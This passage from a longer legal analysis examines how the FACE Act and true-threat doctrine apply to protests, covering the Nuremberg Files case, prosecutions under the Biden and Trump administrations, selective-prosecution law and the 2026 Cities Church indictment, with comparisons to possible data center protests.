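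In 1996 the group presented the "Nuremberg Files," dossiers on about 400 people it hoped would one day be tried for crimes against humanity. About half were people it called abortionists, and the rest included judges, politicians and spouses. A website listed the names from January 1997, with a key explaining that black type meant the person was still working, gray type meant the person was wounded, and a line through the name meant the person was dead.

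Four doctors and two clinics sued. Dr. Warren Hern testified that he took the poster to mean that he would be killed, "as night follows day." In February 1999 a jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded more than $100 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The judge also barred the defendants from distributing the posters with intent to threaten these plaintiffs.

A three-judge panel reversed the verdict in 2001. According to the Guttmacher Institute's summary of the opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski held that the government may not punish political speech merely because it makes an attack by an unrelated third party more likely. In his view, the defendants had carefully avoided making direct threats. A larger group of judges then reheard the case and restored the finding of liability.

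Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, agreed that no poster contained threatening words, but she relied on what the format had come to mean. Because murders had followed earlier posters, a doctor who saw his own name on one would understand that he might be next, and ACLA knew it. She compared the posters to the Ryder rental trucks that a protester had parked at a clinic's entrance in another case. The Oklahoma City bomber had used a Ryder truck, and the clinic's staff understood the reference.

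Under her narrow ruling, ACLA's members could still defend the murders, praise the killers and collect dossiers on their enemies. The court treated the Files as protected speech except where they listed these four doctors, who had also appeared on the posters, alongside the tally of the dead and wounded. It sent the punitive damages back to the lower court, and the courts later cut them to less than $5 million.

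Kozinski dissented, joined by four colleagues. He argued that a true threat warns of harm that the speaker or the speaker's associates will inflict. Warning people that they will be mugged in a certain neighborhood is a threat only if the warning comes from the muggers or their friends. Neither Gunn's nor Patterson's killer was connected to the posters about them. Paul Hill had helped prepare the poster about Britton, but Hill was not a defendant. Kozinski also thought the case for liability weaker than in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*. There, Charles Evers had said "we" in his remark about breaking necks, and boycott organizers had published violators' names, yet Evers won. Judge Stephen Reinhardt added that speech at a political event deserves more protection than a private threat.

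Each side was right about part of the evidence. The record strongly supported the finding that ACLA meant to frighten the doctors. One director testified, "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid," and the group had drafted a "Contract on the Abortion Industry," a title that deliberately alluded to mafia killings. There was much less evidence that ACLA had conveyed that its own people would shoot them. Dr. Elizabeth Newhall, a plaintiff, testified that she feared being identified to strangers like John Salvi, who had killed two clinic workers in 1994. The Justice Department's brief in *American Coalition v. Planned Parenthood* put the question of whether an implicit public message could be a true threat before the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

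The majority's approach matters for the data center disputes because it allows an event to change what ordinary words mean. The gunman who shot at an Indianapolis councilor's door left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." Those words on a lawn sign are still political speech, since they name nobody and thousands of peaceful people use them. A stranger who left the same note on another councilor's doorstep at night the following week would be sending a message much closer to ACLA's.

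### Whether the verdict would survive *Counterman*

The jury in the ACLA case applied a reasonable-person test of the kind that the Supreme Court later found insufficient in *Counterman v. Colorado*. If the Act required nothing more, the verdict would not be upheld today.

But the Act requires an intent to intimidate, which is more than recklessness. Under the instructions, jurors had to decide whether the defendants had used "a threat of force to intimidate or interfere." The trial judge went further when he issued his injunction, finding by clear and convincing evidence that each defendant had specifically intended to make true threats. A speaker with that intent has done more than disregard the risk of being taken as threatening violence.

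A careful court might still order a new trial, because the instruction was loosely worded and the judge made the finding of specific intent while the jury set the damages. Kozinski's objection would also remain, that someone can intend to make a doctor fear strangers without intending to suggest that he will attack the doctor himself. *Counterman*'s definition of a true threat refers to violence by the speaker, which supports Kozinski's view, but the case did not decide whether a statement can be a true threat when the danger comes from others. The verdict would probably survive on intent, so the outcome would depend on how the court resolved that issue.

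### Buffer zones

The FACE Act doesn't create zones that protesters must stay out of, although a judge can order one after a civil suit. Some states and cities have created their own zones.

In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a Colorado law as content-neutral. Within 100 feet of the entrance to a health care facility, the law bars people from approaching within eight feet of another person, without consent, to hand over a leaflet, display a sign, or engage in "oral protest, education, or counseling." But in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down Massachusetts's exclusion zones. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the state could instead pass its own version of the FACE Act, which would target people who obstruct patients and let everyone else stay on the sidewalk.

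Opponents of *Hill* have since asked the Court to overrule it, but in February 2025 the justices declined to hear two such cases, from Carbondale, Illinois, and Englewood, New Jersey, SCOTUSblog reported. Thomas (2025), dissenting in *Coalition Life v. City of Carbondale, Illinois*, wrote that *Hill* was "defunct" and that the Court should tell lower courts so. He noted that the *Dobbs* majority had said *Hill* distorted First Amendment law. Justice Samuel Alito also wanted to hear the case. Carbondale had repealed its ordinance in 2024, which may have made the other justices less willing to take the case.

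*Hill* therefore still binds lower courts, and courts have used it outside clinic cases. The Fifth Circuit quoted it in *White Hat v. Murrill* to explain why Louisiana's pipeline law did not discriminate by viewpoint. Overruling *Hill* would weaken that reasoning but probably not change the result, because *McCullen* also held that a neutral law does not become content-based just because it falls mostly on one kind of speaker. A city that barred protesters from within 100 feet of a data center's gate would take a greater legal risk, especially if no one had tried arresting the people who blocked the gate.

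### Features that limit the law's reach

Several choices in the drafting keep the FACE Act narrower than the state pipeline laws.

| Feature of the FACE Act | What it leaves out | Contrast in a state pipeline law |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only force, threats of force, obstruction and property damage | Trespass alone, insults and loud chanting | Louisiana makes it a felony to stay on a site after an order to leave |
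| It defines "interfere with" and "intimidate" in terms of movement and bodily harm | Delay, lost business and hurt feelings | Oklahoma's felony covers an intent to "impede or inhibit" operations |
| It requires intent and, at clinics, a specific motive | Accidental blockages and unrelated disputes | Louisiana's felony applies whatever the trespasser's purpose |
| It caps a first peaceful blockade at six months | A felony record for a first sit-in | North Dakota allows five years for interfering with construction |
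| It has no special fines for organizations | Groups whose members act alone | Oklahoma can fine a "conspirator" group up to $1 million |

The clause on peaceful picketing adds less than these features do, because the First Amendment would protect picketing without it. Louisiana's law has a similar exemption. The definitions have more effect in court. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Justice Department suit over a protest at a New Jersey synagogue, with permission to refile. She held that the Act does not punish "disruptive, offensive, or hostile advocacy as such" (Higgins, 2026, *US judge tosses Trump lawsuit targeting pro-Palestinian protesters in NJ*).

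Prosecutors can avoid some of these limits by also charging conspiracy against rights, a federal felony dating from 1870 that punishes agreements to injure or intimidate people in the exercise of federal rights. The charge carries up to ten years in prison, even if the plan was a peaceful blockade. Bower and colleagues note that courts have read the conspiracy statute's terms much more broadly than the FACE Act's.

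## Who was prosecuted under the clinic-access law, 2021–2026

Between 2021 and 2024, the Justice Department under President Biden used the FACE Act mainly against people who had blocked abortion clinics. In 2022 it began adding the charge of conspiracy against rights, which allowed much longer sentences. President Trump's appointees reversed course within days of his return to office in January 2025. Critics have accused both administrations of punishing one side of the abortion debate.

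By May 2024, the Biden Justice Department had charged 55 people in 24 cases and won 34 convictions, according to department figures cited in *Congress Should Repeal the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act* (Jipping and Lucas 2025). Jipping and Lucas work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A month later, the department reported at least 25 cases and nearly 60 defendants, according to CBS News' *Trump Justice Dept. limits enforcement of FACE Act*. A few defendants had been violent. One man had fired BB guns at a California Planned Parenthood clinic on 11 occasions, and another had firebombed a Planned Parenthood clinic.

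Jipping and Lucas estimate that the Biden administration brought 60 prosecutions, nearly as many as the previous three administrations combined. But 60 matches the number of defendants, while their figures for earlier presidents appear to count cases. The Biden administration brought about 25 cases, compared with 19 in Trump's first term, 27 under Obama, 16 under George W. Bush and 80 under Clinton. The charges changed more than the number of cases did.

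### The Washington blockade

On October 22, 2020, the anti-abortion activist Lauren Handy led a blockade of a clinic in Washington, DC. She had booked an appointment under a false name. When a worker opened the door, the group pushed in, and a nurse sprained her ankle. Several activists chained and roped themselves together inside while Jonathan Darnel streamed the protest on Facebook. Prosecutors charged ten people, and all were convicted or pleaded guilty. In 2024 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly sentenced Handy to 57 months in prison and Darnel to 34. Jipping and Lucas list other sentences of 21, 24 and 27 months.

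The FACE Act caps prison time at six months or a year for most first offenses, so it would not have allowed those sentences on its own. Prosecutors avoided the caps by adding a charge of conspiracy against rights under 18 U.S.C. 241, a felony with a ten-year maximum. The government argued that the FACE Act secures a right to obtain and provide reproductive health care without obstruction, so people who agree to obstruct a clinic are conspiring to violate that right.

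Jipping and Lucas object to the section 241 charge on the grounds that the FACE Act creates no rights and that *Dobbs* ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Kollar-Kotelly let the charge stand because section 241 also covers rights that come from federal statutes. The Trump administration has since defended the same kind of charge against Gabriella Oropesa, who spray-painted threats on an anti-abortion pregnancy center in Florida. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, argued the appeal herself, according to Just Security's *Separating Fact from Fiction in FACE Act Enforcement*, a reply by former lawyers in that division.

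The stronger objection is that the punishment can be disproportionate. Congress capped the sentence for a first peaceful blockade at six months, but almost every blockade involves an agreement, since one person can rarely block a building. If prosecutors can charge that agreement as a felony carrying up to ten years, the cap protects protesters only when prosecutors choose to respect it. San Francisco's district attorney had the same choice in the Golden Gate Bridge and OpenAI cases.

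The protests did harm patients, though. Laura-Kate Bernstein, who prosecuted FACE Act cases, told CBS News about a woman who needed treatment for a miscarriage and "sobbed and bled in the back of her car" while protesters blocked her way (*Justice Department releases report accusing Biden-era DOJ of uneven enforcement*). A six-month sentence limit may look too low to someone in that position, but raising it is up to Congress.

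### Mark Houck's acquittal

Mark Houck, a Catholic activist, counseled women outside a Planned Parenthood clinic in Philadelphia. In October 2021 he shoved Bruce Love, a 72-year-old volunteer who escorted patients there. Houck said Love had been harassing his 12-year-old son. Philadelphia police filed no charges, and a court dismissed Love's private complaint. Almost a year after the shove, federal prosecutors charged Houck with two FACE Act offenses. Jipping and Lucas write that nearly two dozen armed FBI agents arrested him at home in front of his wife and children, although he had offered to turn himself in. In January 2023 a jury acquitted him after about three hours.

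The jury did not have to give its reasons, but a likely reason for Houck's acquittal is the Act's motive requirement. Jurors who thought he had shoved Love only to protect his son had to acquit him.

Houck then sued the government for malicious prosecution. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the suit because Houck had not overcome the presumption that prosecutors had probable cause. He appealed, and in February 2026 the Trump administration settled with him for $1.1 million, according to his lawyer. The settlement is weak evidence of misconduct, since the government had already won in the trial court. Houck's prosecution still looks like the most doubtful of the Biden-era cases, because he did not block the clinic and local authorities had thought the scuffle too minor to pursue.

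### Attacks on pregnancy centers and churches

After a draft of the *Dobbs* opinion leaked in May 2022, vandals began attacking pregnancy centers and Catholic churches, some with firebombs. A center in Buffalo, New York, spent nearly $400,000 on repairs and security. Jipping and Lucas count about 77 attacks on pregnancy centers and 98 on Catholic churches by the end of that year. The Justice Department charged 26 people under the FACE Act in 2022, none of them over those attacks.

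The main counts come from people with a stake in the dispute, so the table gives the origin of each.

| What was counted | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on pregnancy centers and other anti-abortion groups, by December 2024 | 95 | Jipping and Lucas |
| Attacks on Catholic churches, by December 2024 | 311 | Jipping and Lucas |
| People charged with vandalizing pregnancy centers under Biden | 5 | Justice Department report of 2026, cited by the Heritage Foundation's Roger Severino |
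| FACE Act cases against abortion opponents, January 2021 to May 2024 | 22 of 24 (92%) | Derived from Jipping and Lucas |
| FACE Act cases against abortion opponents, 1994 to 2024 | 205 of 211 (97%) | Office of Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican |

The 97% figure has become the best-known evidence of bias. In *From Tool to Weapon*, Severino (2026) presented it to a House subcommittee as a reason to repeal the Act. On its own it proves little, because for most of those thirty years nearly everyone blocking clinic doors opposed abortion. The share was also lower under Biden than over the whole period. But attacks on pregnancy centers had become far more common by then, so one might have expected a fair department to bring many more of those cases.

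Attorney General Merrick Garland told Congress that the people who vandalized pregnancy centers had struck "at night, in the dark." The clinic blockaders had shown their faces, and some had filmed themselves. Just Security reports that the FBI offered rewards of up to $25,000 in more than a dozen attacks on pregnancy centers, and that many nighttime attacks on abortion clinics also went unsolved. FBI Director Christopher Wray testified in November 2022 that about 70% of the bureau's abortion-related violence and threat cases since *Dobbs* involved attacks on anti-abortion organizations.

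Prosecutors convicted some of the attackers they found. Four of the five people charged over attacks on pregnancy centers belonged to one Florida group, and the fifth had vandalized a center in Bowling Green, Ohio. In Wisconsin, investigators used DNA to catch a man who had firebombed an anti-abortion group's office in Madison. He was sentenced to seven and a half years under the federal arson law, so he does not appear in counts of FACE Act cases.

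Jipping and Lucas respond that how hard a case is to solve depends on how much effort investigators put in. They note that investigators spent tens of thousands of hours on a series of attacks on Jehovah's Witness halls in Washington State. They concede that the FBI has not published how many hours its agents spent investigating attacks on pregnancy centers, the figure that would best test their claim.

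The Trump administration had good reason to look for cases its predecessor had ignored, but as of April 2026 it had not charged anyone new over an attack on a pregnancy center, according to Just Security. This is the strongest evidence for Garland's explanation. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they have until mid-2027 to charge people over the attacks of mid-2022.

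The former officials are less convincing when they attribute the increase in clinic prosecutions to a surge in violence and blockades around *Dobbs*. But prosecutors waited until 2022 to bring cases over the 2020 Washington blockade and a 2021 blockade near Nashville, Tennessee, for which they charged 11 people. In a December 2022 speech, Associate Attorney General Vanita Gupta said that *Dobbs* had made enforcing the Act more urgent. The department's priorities had changed, partly because its leaders supported abortion rights, but that does not establish that it punished people for opposing abortion. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, recorded at least 470,226 incidents of picketing from 2020 to 2024, and Bernstein said prosecutors did not charge people who merely stood by with signs.

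### The pardons and the Mizelle memo

On January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act, including the ten from the Washington blockade. Most sources give that number, but Just Security reports 24. He did not pardon anyone convicted of attacking a pregnancy center.

The next day Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff, sent the Civil Rights Division a memo allowing new "abortion-related" cases only in "extraordinary circumstances," such as death, serious bodily harm or serious property damage, and only with the division head's approval. He left other cases to local authorities. Mizelle cited the attacks after *Dobbs* and wrote that prosecuting almost exclusively abortion opponents was "not the evenhanded administration of justice," as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported.

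Mizelle also told the division to drop three civil lawsuits. They were in federal courts in Ohio, Florida and Pennsylvania, according to docket numbers the Justice Department later published, though Catholic News Agency listed Tennessee instead of Florida. The Pennsylvania defendant, Matthew Connolly, locked himself in a bathroom at a Philadelphia Planned Parenthood clinic for nearly three hours in August 2021. Staff evacuated the building because they did not know whether he had a bomb. The clinic canceled at least 44 appointments, some for cancer screenings, according to WHYY's *As feds drop FACE Act cases in Philly and elsewhere*.

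Under Mizelle's standard, someone who closes a clinic for a day without hurting anyone or breaking much will rarely face federal charges. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casten (2025), a group of House Democrats called the memo potentially illegal and argued that officials have a duty to enforce the laws Congress passes. However, administrations have wide freedom to set priorities, and Mizelle still allowed for charges in serious cases.

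Some clinics reported more trouble soon afterward. Julie Burkhart, who runs a clinic in Casper, Wyoming, said her staff called the police at least three times in early February 2025 because people were keeping patients and workers from parking. A clinic director in Charlotte, North Carolina, said out-of-state protesters had emboldened local ones to walk into traffic. Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Clinics Boost Security as DOJ Limits Federal Shield Law* (2025) reported both accounts and said clinics were adding security.

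These are early accounts from people who oppose the new policy, and they don't show how many blockades took place nationally. Darnel, whom Trump had pardoned, said there had been no wave of new blockades. He wrote to NPR's Lucas that "unfortunately, most pro-lifers are still afraid" because states still punish civil disobedience. If he is right, ordinary trespass laws deter many potential blockaders without federal help. In Pennsylvania, a Democratic legislator introduced a bill to copy much of the FACE Act into state law.

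### The 2026 report on the Biden prosecutions

On April 14, 2026, the Justice Department published a report on the clinic-access cases brought under the Biden administration. The report is 37 pages long, with more than 800 pages of exhibits, according to Religion Clause's *Justice Department Report Charges Biden Administration with Weaponization of FACE Act Enforcement* (2026). The department said it had reviewed about 700,000 internal records and concluded that prosecutors had worked too closely with abortion rights groups, withheld evidence from defendants, tried to keep religious people off juries and asked for harsher sentences for abortion opponents.

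Sanjay Patel, the department's lead FACE Act prosecutor, called the National Abortion Federation's security director an "MVP" for bringing incidents to the department's attention. He also served as a reference when the federation applied to a private foundation, which gave it $90,000 in 2021 and $100,000 in 2022, according to *15 Shocking Revelations from the DOJ's FACE Act Weaponization Report* by the Thomas More Society, a law firm that represented Houck and Handy. The department found no record of ethics approval for the reference.

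Prosecutors routinely take information from groups that represent victims, and Julius Nam, a former federal prosecutor, told CBS News that he saw nothing to suggest Patel's team had relied on it unthinkingly. The grant reference is harder to defend, because a prosecutor who helps an organization raise money while it is referring people to him for investigation gives those people good reason to doubt his impartiality, even if they all broke the law.

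The Justice Department reported that Biden's prosecutors had requested average sentences of 26.8 months for abortion opponents and 12.3 months for abortion rights activists. Just Security responds that many of the blockaders were repeat offenders who had acted in organized groups, while two of the three pregnancy-center cases involved only misdemeanors. That response is incomplete because prosecutors also choose the charges, although they did use the conspiracy felony against both the Florida group and the blockaders. The comparison includes only five abortion rights activists, so a single case can change their average a great deal.

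The sentences are more troubling. One of the Florida defendants, who had painted messages such as "WE'RE COMING for U," received a year and a day, and Oropesa received 120 days. The Washington blockaders whom Jipping and Lucas list received at least 21 months. For a first offense, the FACE Act punishes threats more severely than peaceful obstruction, yet people who threatened a pregnancy center received shorter sentences than people who blocked a clinic. Different judges imposed these sentences, and the Washington blockade had injured a nurse, so the gap doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased, but it shows how far the conspiracy charge can upset Congress's ranking of the offenses.

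Critics also object to how the department produced its account. Just before publication, it fired four prosecutors who had worked on these cases, including Patel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department fires 4 prosecutors accused of bias against anti-abortion activists* (2026). The legal group Democracy Forward noted that the department had assigned the report to its Office of Legal Policy instead of the inspector general or the office that investigates professional misconduct. Gilbert (2026), a former prosecutor in the Civil Rights Division, pointed out in *Why Is the Weaponization Report So … Normal?* that Trump had assumed "weaponization" existed when he ordered the inquiry, and she feared that officials would use the findings to prosecute career staff. The department also attributed Houck's settlement to misconduct without mentioning that a judge had dismissed his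 claims. These objections are good reasons to distrust the department's conclusions, but the emails and the grant reference still need to be explained.

### What courts require

The leading precedent on selective prosecution is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles asked for the prosecutors' files, offering evidence that all 24 crack cases the local federal defender's office closed in 1991 involved Black defendants. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Court that a list of people who had been charged was not enough, and that the defendants first had to produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not.

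The rule explains why these claims nearly always fail. A defendant must identify people whom prosecutors could have convicted of the same offense but did not prosecute. The evidence is usually in the government's files, which she can't see until she has produced some of it. She must also show that prosecutors acted for a discriminatory purpose.

Civil disobedience is usually public, so people who practice it, including Stop AI's members, are easier to charge than saboteurs who hide. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of David Wayte, who had written to officials announcing his refusal to register for the draft. The government had prosecuted men who refused publicly while hundreds of thousands of others quietly failed to register. The Court reasoned that the government had acted on the cases that came to its attention and had not singled Wayte out for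 protesting.

In *Frederick Douglass Foundation, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2023), a federal appeals court made it easier to bring free speech claims over selective enforcement. In the summer of 2020, people painted "Black Lives Matter" and similar messages on streets and buildings across Washington, and the police arrested none of them for it, according to the complaint. On August 1, the police arrested two students for writing "Black Pre-Born Lives Matter" in washable chalk on a public sidewalk. The groups that had organized the students' rally sued the city. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that people who bring such claims do not have to prove a discriminatory motive, but must show that the authorities treated them differently from others in a similar position, and that the difference was based on viewpoint. The court let the groups' free speech claim go forward.

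The claim failed in February 2026, when the trial judge ruled for the city because the groups had not proved that they were similarly situated to the protesters whom police had left alone. The groups appealed. *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Baptist, McIntyre and colleagues, 2026) cites police video of officers standing by while someone spray-painted "I can't breathe" on a street 15 days after the chalk arrests. In July the appeal was still at the briefing stage, and the case had not reached a jury.

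### Testing both administrations

The people convicted over the Washington blockade would probably lose under *Armstrong* or *Frederick Douglass Foundation*. Rao wrote that legitimate reasons for treating two people differently include the strength of the evidence and the deterrent value of a prosecution. The evidence against a woman who appears on a livestream is stronger than the evidence against a masked vandal whom nobody has identified. The blockaders would need to find an abortion rights activist who physically blocked a pregnancy center and whom the FBI identified but prosecutors did not charge. The published tallies list attacks but do not name such a person, and Just Security says activists rarely, if ever, blockade pregnancy centers.

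Love himself was a better comparison for Houck. Jipping and Lucas write that Love had physically interfered earlier that day while Houck was talking to two women near a pregnancy center, and that Love testified he wanted to stop Houck from referring them there. The FACE Act protects such referrals too. If Love used force or blocked anyone's way, prosecutors charged Houck but not Love for similar conduct on the same day. But a court would have asked whether Love's interference was comparable to a shove that knocked someone down, and Houck would probably have lost on that point.

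A claim against the Trump administration could start from its written policy. Suppose the department charges an abortion rights activist for peacefully blocking a pregnancy center after declining to charge someone who blocked an abortion clinic in the same way. The Mizelle memo would help her show that the difference was deliberate, which is evidence defendants almost never have. But if the department applied the memo to both kinds of facility, as Mizelle's term "abortion-related" would allow, it would have charged neither person and she would have no claim. According to Just Security, the department treats the two differently, but this is largely untested in court because there have been no new pregnancy-center cases. Protesters charged with obstructing a place of worship might try the same comparison.

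Oropesa is the closest existing example. Her vandalism caused no death, serious injury or serious property damage, so she would probably not have met Mizelle's test for federal charges. The department nevertheless kept defending her conviction while Trump pardoned the clinic blockaders. Her case is difficult because Biden's prosecutors charged her, a jury convicted her before the policy changed, and courts cannot order a president to pardon someone. The department could also argue that she had threatened people and the blockaders had not.

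Clinics have no comparable claim when prosecutors don't protect them. In *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Supreme Court said that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. A clinic can still sue blockaders under the FACE Act, but that costs money. It can also ask its state's attorney general to sue, but the response depends on who holds the office.

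## The clinic-access law used against protests at a church and a synagogue

In January 2025 the Trump administration restricted the FACE Act's use at abortion clinics. That September its Justice Department began using a little-used part of the same law, which protects places of worship, to sue protesters over a demonstration outside a New Jersey synagogue. In January 2026 the department charged nine people, two of them journalists, over a protest inside a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. Both cases depend on how much disruption counts as force, a threat or obstruction, which legislators also have to decide when they write a law to protect data centers.

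### The unused provision

The worship provision protects anyone lawfully exercising religious freedom at a place of worship. It covers the same acts as the clinic provision, under the same narrow definitions, but lacks the clinic provision's motive requirement. A protester who blocks a church door because of a pastor's politics can therefore violate it without objecting to the religion.

Prosecutors did not use the FACE Act's worship provision for three decades because they preferred 18 U.S.C. 247, which covers attacks on religious property and worshippers. They used section 247 against Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in South Carolina in 2015. As Bower and colleagues recount, a Justice Department official told two senators in 2016 that the department had filed no worship cases under the FACE Act because section 247 was available. But section 247 requires force or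 a threat of force, so it does not cover people who peacefully block a doorway. It also requires proof of a link to interstate commerce, which the FACE Act does not.

That missing requirement is the main reason lawyers doubt that the provision is constitutional. Like the clinic provisions, it depends largely on Congress's power over interstate commerce, because the Act's other basis, the Fourteenth Amendment, does not let Congress regulate private citizens acting on their own. Courts upheld the clinic provisions under the commerce power because clinics sell a service and Congress had found that blockades reduced interstate trade in it. Congress made no such finding about worship.

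The Supreme Court has twice refused to extend the commerce power to local conduct that isn't economic. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), it struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, even though Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the economic cost. Judge John Walker of the Second Circuit applied this reasoning to the worship provision in 2021, in a lawsuit over clashes in New York between followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement and their opponents. He called disrupting worshippers "local, non-economic conduct." His colleagues decided the case on other grounds, so his opinion is not binding precedent.

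The government can answer that churches employ people, own buildings and raise money across state lines. But the Act punishes disrupting worship, not disrupting a church's business, and the *Morrison* Court refused to add up the economic effects of noneconomic violence. A similar federal law protecting data centers would not face this problem, since they sell computing across the country.

### The protest at Cities Church

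On January 18, 2026, protesters interrupted a Sunday service at Cities Church in St. Paul. One of its pastors was then a high-ranking official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Earlier that month, a federal immigration agent had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis.

According to the indictment, the protesters met in a supermarket parking lot, where Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, and Chauntyll Allen, a member of the St. Paul school board, gave instructions for what they called "Operation Pullup." One group sat among the congregation without revealing themselves. A second group then came in and started the protest, and the first group joined in. They blew whistles, chanted "ICE Out!" and filled most of the main aisle. Prosecutors say that congregants feared a mass shooting, that most of them fled, and that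 one was injured.

The congregants' fear was understandable. Less than five months earlier, a gunman had killed two children during Mass at a Catholic church in Minneapolis, and congregants who heard sudden shouting in their sanctuary could not know what would come next. The indictment also alleges that one protester told children that their parents were Nazis who would "burn in hell." Worshippers have a strong claim to be left alone in their own building, and the First Amendment gave the protesters no right to be there.

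Federal prosecutors charged the first nine defendants on January 29. Harmeet Dhillon, who then ran the Civil Rights Division, said in February that "every single person who participated in this should be arrested," and a second indictment added about thirty people. By June the case had 38 defendants. Court papers number them up to 39, so prosecutors appear to have dropped one. All 38 had pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

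Each defendant faces two felony counts:

- **Violating the FACE Act.** The maximum is ten years because prosecutors allege a bodily injury. Without the injury, a first offender would face at most a year.
- **Conspiracy against rights.** This also carries up to ten years, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The combined maximum sentence is 20 years. At least nine of those years depend on the alleged injury, but the indictment does not explain what the injury was or how it happened.

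### Whether the indictment describes a crime

In June, lawyers for 33 of the defendants asked the judge to dismiss both counts, according to KFGO's *Protesters involved in St. Paul church demonstration file motion to drop charges* (2026). In *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, Marti, Repp and colleagues (2026) argue that the indictment's 41 detailed allegations would not amount to either crime even if all of them were true. The protesters had planned to disrupt a service, but federal law forbids that only when people use force, threats or obstruction.

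The table compares the main allegations with the Act's definitions and draws on Lemon's livestream, which Bower and colleagues checked against the first indictment.

| Alleged conduct | What prosecutors must show | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chanting, whistling and punching the air | A threat of force | Poorly. None of the quoted chants promises violence, and a listener's fear is not enough without an intent to intimidate. |
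| Standing in most of the main aisle and the front rows | Obstruction of the way in or out | Arguably. The Act covers making passage "unreasonably difficult," but the video shows people leaving through three exits. |
| Standing close to a pastor on three sides and questioning him | Restriction of his movement | Weakly. He answered the questions and then walked away. |
| Lemon "posted himself" at the main door and obstructed people leaving | Obstruction of the way out | Very poorly. The video shows him holding the door open. |
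| Insulting children's parents | A threat of force | Not at all. It was cruel, but the speaker did not threaten to hurt anyone. |

The defendants' motion is wrong where it claims that protesters violate the Act only if they block the doors completely. The defendants have a stronger argument that an aisle inside a church is not a way "to or from" it.

The judge cannot consider the video at this stage because the court has to assume that the allegations are true. An indictment that repeats the words of the statute often survives even if the evidence is thin. The judge could therefore let the FACE Act count go to trial, and a jury could still acquit everyone.

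The conspiracy count has a more technical weakness. It describes the right the defendants allegedly conspired against as "the First Amendment right of religious freedom at a place of religious worship." But a private person who shouts during a sermon does not violate the First Amendment. The Act does protect worshippers from private people, but only from force, threats and obstruction, and the indictment left these out of its description of the right.

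The defense lawyers cite the Eleventh Circuit's 2025 ruling in Gabriella Oropesa's appeal, in which the court described the Act's clinic provision as creating a right to be free from "threatened and actual force." A judge might still interpret the indictment as including the missing words.

If the conspiracy count goes to trial, much will depend on the jury instructions. In the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, judges tell jurors that the statute's verbs cover "any conduct intended to prevent the free action of other persons." Filling an aisle could meet that test even if it did not meet the FACE Act's definition of obstruction. The defense wants a narrower standard based on true threats and relies on a Tenth Circuit ruling that does not bind the court in St. Paul.

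Prosecutors must also prove that each defendant joined the plan intending to interfere with the worshippers' rights. Ian Austin, an Army veteran, argues that the indictment itself describes a different goal, opposing ICE. That argument is stronger against the conspiracy count than against the FACE Act count. But people can have two goals, and the protesters chose to arrive during a service because it would be disruptive.

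Much of the indictment describes ordinary organizing. It lists preparing a flyer, sharing it on social media and driving to the church together as acts in furtherance of the conspiracy. Conspiracy law allows this because such an act can be lawful in itself, as long as it advances an unlawful plan. Activists who planned a surprise sit-in at a data center would leave similar texts and flyers, which would be evidence of a felony only if the activists had agreed to do something the statute forbids.

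One alleged threat already looks doubtful. The indictment alleges that Levy Armstrong declared that the time for judgment had come. Her lawyer said in a November court filing, which Burris describes in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, that a pastor named Parnell had instead told the grand jury that she said "judgment begins in the House of God." Parnell testified that he recognized this as a quotation from the Bible. Levy Armstrong denies saying it, and her lawyer accepts that a jury may have to decide whether she did. Even Parnell's version is hard to see as a threat of violence.

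State law covers some of what happened. In Minnesota, refusing to leave private property when the occupant asks is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 90 days in jail, and the state has its own law against physically blocking the way into or out of a religious building. State law is less able to punish shouting. In *State v. Hensel* (2017), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on disturbing a meeting because it was broad enough to cover a great deal of protected speech. Congress did not write the FACE Act to fill that gap, though the gap is a fair complaint for anyone who thinks shouting down a church service deserves more than a trespass charge.

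### The journalists

Don Lemon, a former CNN anchor who now has his own online show, and Georgia Fort, an independent reporter, say they went to Cities Church to cover the protest. Federal authorities arrested both, and later a third independent journalist, Shane Bollman.

Prosecutors treat Lemon and Fort as participants. They allege that Lemon told his audience about a "resistance" operation, reminded others not to reveal its target, and asked the pastor questions meant to promote the protesters' message. They also point to his remark that the experience was "traumatic and uncomfortable," which he allegedly said was the purpose. Fort allegedly stood near the pastor during the questioning and stood in front of a minivan in the parking lot while interviewing Levy Armstrong.

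Dhillon wrote that being a journalist "doesn't give you a pass to break the law." She was right about the legal rule. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that laws that apply to everyone also apply to reporters, so filming a blockade does not protect someone who joins it. Biden's prosecutors won a conviction against Jonathan Darnel, who had livestreamed the Washington clinic blockade.

The difficulty for prosecutors is proving that Lemon and Fort joined a conspiracy. Being present, knowing about a plan or even approving of it does not make someone a conspirator. On the video Lemon says several times that he isn't with the group, telling one congregant, "I'm a journalist, they're activists." Keeping the location secret is also weak evidence, because reporters often learn of an event in advance on condition that they don't publish the details. Accepting that condition from Stop AI before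 a blockade would not make a reporter a member of the group.

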